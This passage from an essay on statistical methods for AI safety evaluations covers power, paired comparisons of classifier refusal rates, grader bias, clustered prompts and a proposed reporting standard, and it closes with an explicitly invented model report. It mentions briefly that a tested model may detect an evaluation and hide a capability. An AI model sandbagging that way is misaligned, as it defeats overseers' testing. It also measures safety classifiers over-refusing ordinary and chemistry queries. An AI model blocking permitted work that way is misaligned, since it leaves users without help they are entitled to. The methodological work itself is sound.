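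Detecting a difference between two models' harm rates is harder than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranges from 15% with 250 prompts to 59% with 2,100, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. These figures depend only on the sizes of the suites. One of the eight measures excessive refusals and another is a multiple-choice test, so neither could measure the rate of harmful answers at any size.

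Besides using more prompts, evaluators can get stronger evidence from a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones. In a red-team exercise, testers actively try to make the model misbehave. If a team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt favours safety by 9 to 1. If those rates were 90% and 85%, it would favour safety by only 1.5 to 1. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, in which the team tries the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Without one, a failed attempt could mean that the model is safe or that the testers were not good enough. Even with one, the result may be misleading if the tested model detects the evaluation and suppresses the capability.

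The whole exercise counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because testers choose each prompt in light of earlier answers.

### A worked example: refusals with constitutional classifiers

In February 2025 Anthropic announced classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for information about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38%, an increase that was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000. If the figure is in percentage points, it amounts to 19 conversations.

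The uncertainty depends on how the researchers made the comparison. If they used the same 5,000 conversations and model outputs with and without the classifiers, the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, because a classifier can block an answer but can't make the model answer a question it would have refused. The exact 95% interval for the increase would then be 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.000004. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes this paired procedure for a smaller test on chemistry questions, so the researchers plausibly used it here too.

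The increase may have seemed non-significant because the analysis ignored that both refusal rates were measured on the same conversations. The paper computes binomial error bars, which are suitable for a single rate but not for the difference between two paired rates. If the samples had been independent, an increase of 0.38 points would be non-significant whenever the unguarded model refused more than about 0.8% of conversations. For example, if it refused 2%, the 95% interval would be −0.2 to 1.0 points.

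The table shows which margins each analysis would support, using 90% intervals.

| Margin for the increase | Paired: 0.25 to 0.56 points | Independent, 2% refused without classifiers: −0.10 to 0.86 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | Worse by more than the margin | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 points | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 1 point | Within the margin | Within the margin |

Both analyses support the claim that the classifiers added less than 1 percentage point to the refusal rate. The announcement gives no margin for ordinary traffic, but when the researchers tuned the classifiers, they allowed an increase of at most 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. If that limit is used as the margin, the result on ordinary traffic is inconclusive, even in the paired analysis.

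If the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, a service with a million ordinary conversations a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later listed this increase as a trade-off that frustrates users, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the refusal rate and the amount of computing required limited the system's viability.

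Cunningham and colleagues tested an improved system on a month of real traffic, without letting it affect users, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. They give no confidence interval, though a month of traffic is probably enough to make the sampling error small. They compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but a table in their paper lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for their version of the previous-generation system. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from other differences, such as the traffic or the classifiers' settings.

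The average also obscures a larger effect on chemistry. In 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% (95% interval about 2.4% to 4.7%), roughly nine times the effect in ordinary traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.5% of the easier ones in MMLU. A chemist deciding whether to use the system would learn much more from these figures than from the overall average.

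### Errors that the interval leaves out

An interval computed from test items reflects randomness in which items were chosen and, if the model samples its answers, in what it generated. It does not show how much the score would change with a different prompt format, grader or software.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. With 300 items per benchmark, the model's scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. A 95% interval for 300 independent items extends at most 5.7 points to either side, so sampling error can't plausibly explain such gaps. The scores differed partly because the packages scored different things. For example, one package compared the probabilities of complete answers, while another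 compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.

Li and colleagues also varied the prompt, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples and the scoring method within one package. On each of five benchmarks, some change of settings reversed the order of at least two of the three models. On XSTest, which measures excessive refusals, all six possible rankings occurred. Some reversals may be noise, because models with similar scores can easily swap places on about 300 items. The study covers only three small models, so the size of the effect may differ for larger ones.

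Using identical settings before and after an edit removes error that the settings introduce equally in both models, but not error that arises because the settings affect the two models differently. Li and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of their models in 54 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. The median difference was 1.7 points, but one combination differed by 20.7. An evaluator who tested only one prompt format could thus find the same kind of compression harmless or very damaging. Repeating the paired comparison with a second reasonable format checks for this with little extra work. For agents, the evaluator should also vary the scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that surround the model.

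Correlated items make the interval too narrow. Safety benchmarks often contain many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance of the measured rate increases by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4. A test with 3,000 prompts is equivalent to about 880 independent ones, so finding no failures supports a bound of roughly 0.3% instead of 0.1%. Kaur notes that this calculation is only approximate for rare events and recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the variation between templates directly.

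Running a small set of test items repeatedly doesn't make up for having too few. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, had only eight test cases, and its apparent gains came entirely from one of them. Even if two systems performed differently on all eight, one would have to win every case to reach the 5% level in a two-sided sign test, no matter how often each case was run. Seven wins out of eight give a p-value of 0.07.

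Automated graders introduce bias that a larger sample can't remove. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked a grader that detects refusals by phrases such as "I cannot". An independent judge found 80 refusals among 160 answers. The keyword grader caught only 46 of them and wrongly flagged one other answer, giving a refusal rate of 29% instead of 50%. This error may not cancel when an evaluator compares an edited model with the original. When the study changed models' internal activations at the strongest setting, the grader and the judge agreed on only half of the answers, partly because the model had begun to repeat itself.

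Checking only the answers that a grader flags can't reveal the ones it missed. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a blind hand check of 67 flagged answers, of which 63 were real refusals. That precision of 94% (95% interval 85% to 98%) suggests few false alarms. But the keyword grader in *Look Before You Steer* had a precision of 98% and still missed 43% of refusals. Missed cases are especially serious for a claim about rare harm. If a grader missed 43% of harmful answers, the evaluator would need about 5,200 trials without a flag, instead of 2,995, to support a bound of 0.1%.

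The definition of a refusal can matter as much as the grader's accuracy. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading language models on prompts about biological research. The models refused 30.2% of the time when only direct and indirect refusals counted, 31.5% when empty or irrelevant responses also counted, and 47.3% when partial answers did too. All three rates come from the same responses, so a narrow interval around any one of them is useful only if readers know which definition it uses.

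Finally, the test may lack the right questions. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models an evaluator whose tests detect dangerous abilities reliably up to a certain level and only 10% of the time above it. As an AI model's true ability rises past that level, the evaluator underestimates it more and more. Kaur points out that a clean result applies to prompts like those in the test. It places no limit on harm in real use without a further assumption about how the test prompts relate to the prompts in real use.

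### What current guidance recommends

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) helped introduce standard statistical methods to language-model evaluation. It recommended clustered standard errors, which account for related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Bowyer and colleagues later showed that even these are too small when a benchmark has little data, and proposed Bayesian models for such cases.

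Many safety benchmarks still report no error bars. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on the share of responses that passed or failed, typically without a confidence interval. Although 94% acknowledged uncertainty in some way, they usually did so in a disclaimer, which doesn't help a reader judge whether a 2-point difference is meaningful.

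Developers' own reports have similar gaps. Kaur examined nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. It comes from the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. However, the developers generated five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

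*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the variation between questions from other variation. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report also recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions of their statistical model and sometimes report results from more than one model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft of preliminary practices for testing language models and agents, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026.

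Developers can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers this argument good for models with low enough capabilities, if there is also evidence that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the danger threshold. This fits the exact tests above, in which models near the threshold are the hardest to clear.

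Two scholarly proposals come closer to a rule for wording results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, recommends equivalence tests with bounds fixed in advance instead of claims of "no significant difference". It also recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, returns "inconclusive" instead of "pass" or "fail" when the confidence interval includes the threshold, which is useful when an evaluator has too little data to support either verdict.

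### A reporting standard

The following standard combines this guidance with the statistical results from earlier sections. It applies to image and language models, and to claims about usefulness and harm.

1. State the estimand, including the kind of prompts, the unit of analysis and the definition of a failure, because the same responses can give a refusal rate of 30% or 47%.
2. Fix the margin in advance and explain what a change of that size would mean for users, because anyone who has seen the result can choose a margin that it meets.
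3. Give the number of independent items, the number of responses per item and the exact number of failures, because 1,640 responses to 328 prompts contain less information than responses to 1,640 different prompts.
4. Name the estimator, software and grader, with any known bias, because a larger sample doesn't correct a grader that misses refusals or the bias of plug-in FID. (For FID, a debiased estimate is better.)
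5. List the sources of randomness that the interval covers, because an interval for one edited model does not show how the result would vary if the developer repeated the edit with another seed.
6. Report an interval for the paired difference between the models, because separate error bars can make a clear increase in refusals look like noise.
7. Report the power calculated before the test, for both a harmless edit and the smallest change that matters, because readers need to know whether the test could have reached either conclusion.
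8. Show results for the groups of prompts or users most likely to be harmed, with enough items in each, because a small average change can hide a large one among chemists.
9. Release item-level results where this is safe, because readers can't reconstruct disagreements or check for clusters from two averages. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the developer can release anonymous item and template numbers with the scores.
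10. Use "equivalent" if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin, "worse" if it lies entirely beyond the margin on the harmful side, and "inconclusive" if it crosses that margin, because "no significant difference" does not distinguish a harmless edit from a weak test.

If only a worsening matters, "no worse by more than the margin" is more accurate than "equivalent". Sometimes a result clearly shows a change but not whether the change exceeds the margin, as in the paired analysis of the classifiers with a margin of 0.5 points. The report should then state both findings.

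### A short model report

The following report is invented, but a real one need not be much longer.

A developer fine-tuned a language model to refuse more harmful requests. The evaluation compares the fine-tuned model with the original on three estimands: accuracy on general questions, accuracy on chemistry questions, and the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The developer registered the margins, sample sizes and analysis before testing. Both models answered every item once, with the same software and prompt format.

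| | General accuracy | Chemistry accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 point either way | 2 points either way | Rise of 0.1 points |
| Independent items | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Result | 220 answers lost, 200 gained | 240 answers lost, 120 gained | 0 before, 1 after |
| Estimated change | −0.3 points | −4.0 points | +0.03 points |
| Interval for the change | −0.9 to +0.2 points | −5.0 to −3.0 points | Rise of at most 0.16 points |
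| Power if the edit is harmless | 80% | 93% | 74% |
| Verdict | Equivalent | Worse | Inconclusive |

The accuracy intervals are 90% intervals for the paired change. The power figures assume disagreement rates of 7% on general questions and 10% on chemistry. For harmful answers, the table gives the exact one-sided 95% bound on the edited model's rate, which also limits the increase. The power in that column assumes a true rate of 0.01%. If harm were as large as the margin, the test would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

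Measured accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on questions of the same kind. The grader recognised 196 of 200 known harmful answers, and correcting for this miss rate barely changes the bound. The intervals account for variation from the choice of items and the randomness of the answers, but not from the fine-tuning seed, because the developer trained only one edited version. All item-level scores are public, but the harmful requests are not.

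The developer may claim that general accuracy changed by less than 1 point, but must also report that the edit damaged chemistry. The test does not support a claim that harmful answers did not become more frequent, because the bound of 0.16 points exceeds the margin. A new test could support that claim if it used 4,750 harmful requests and allowed at most one failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01% would pass it 92% of the time.
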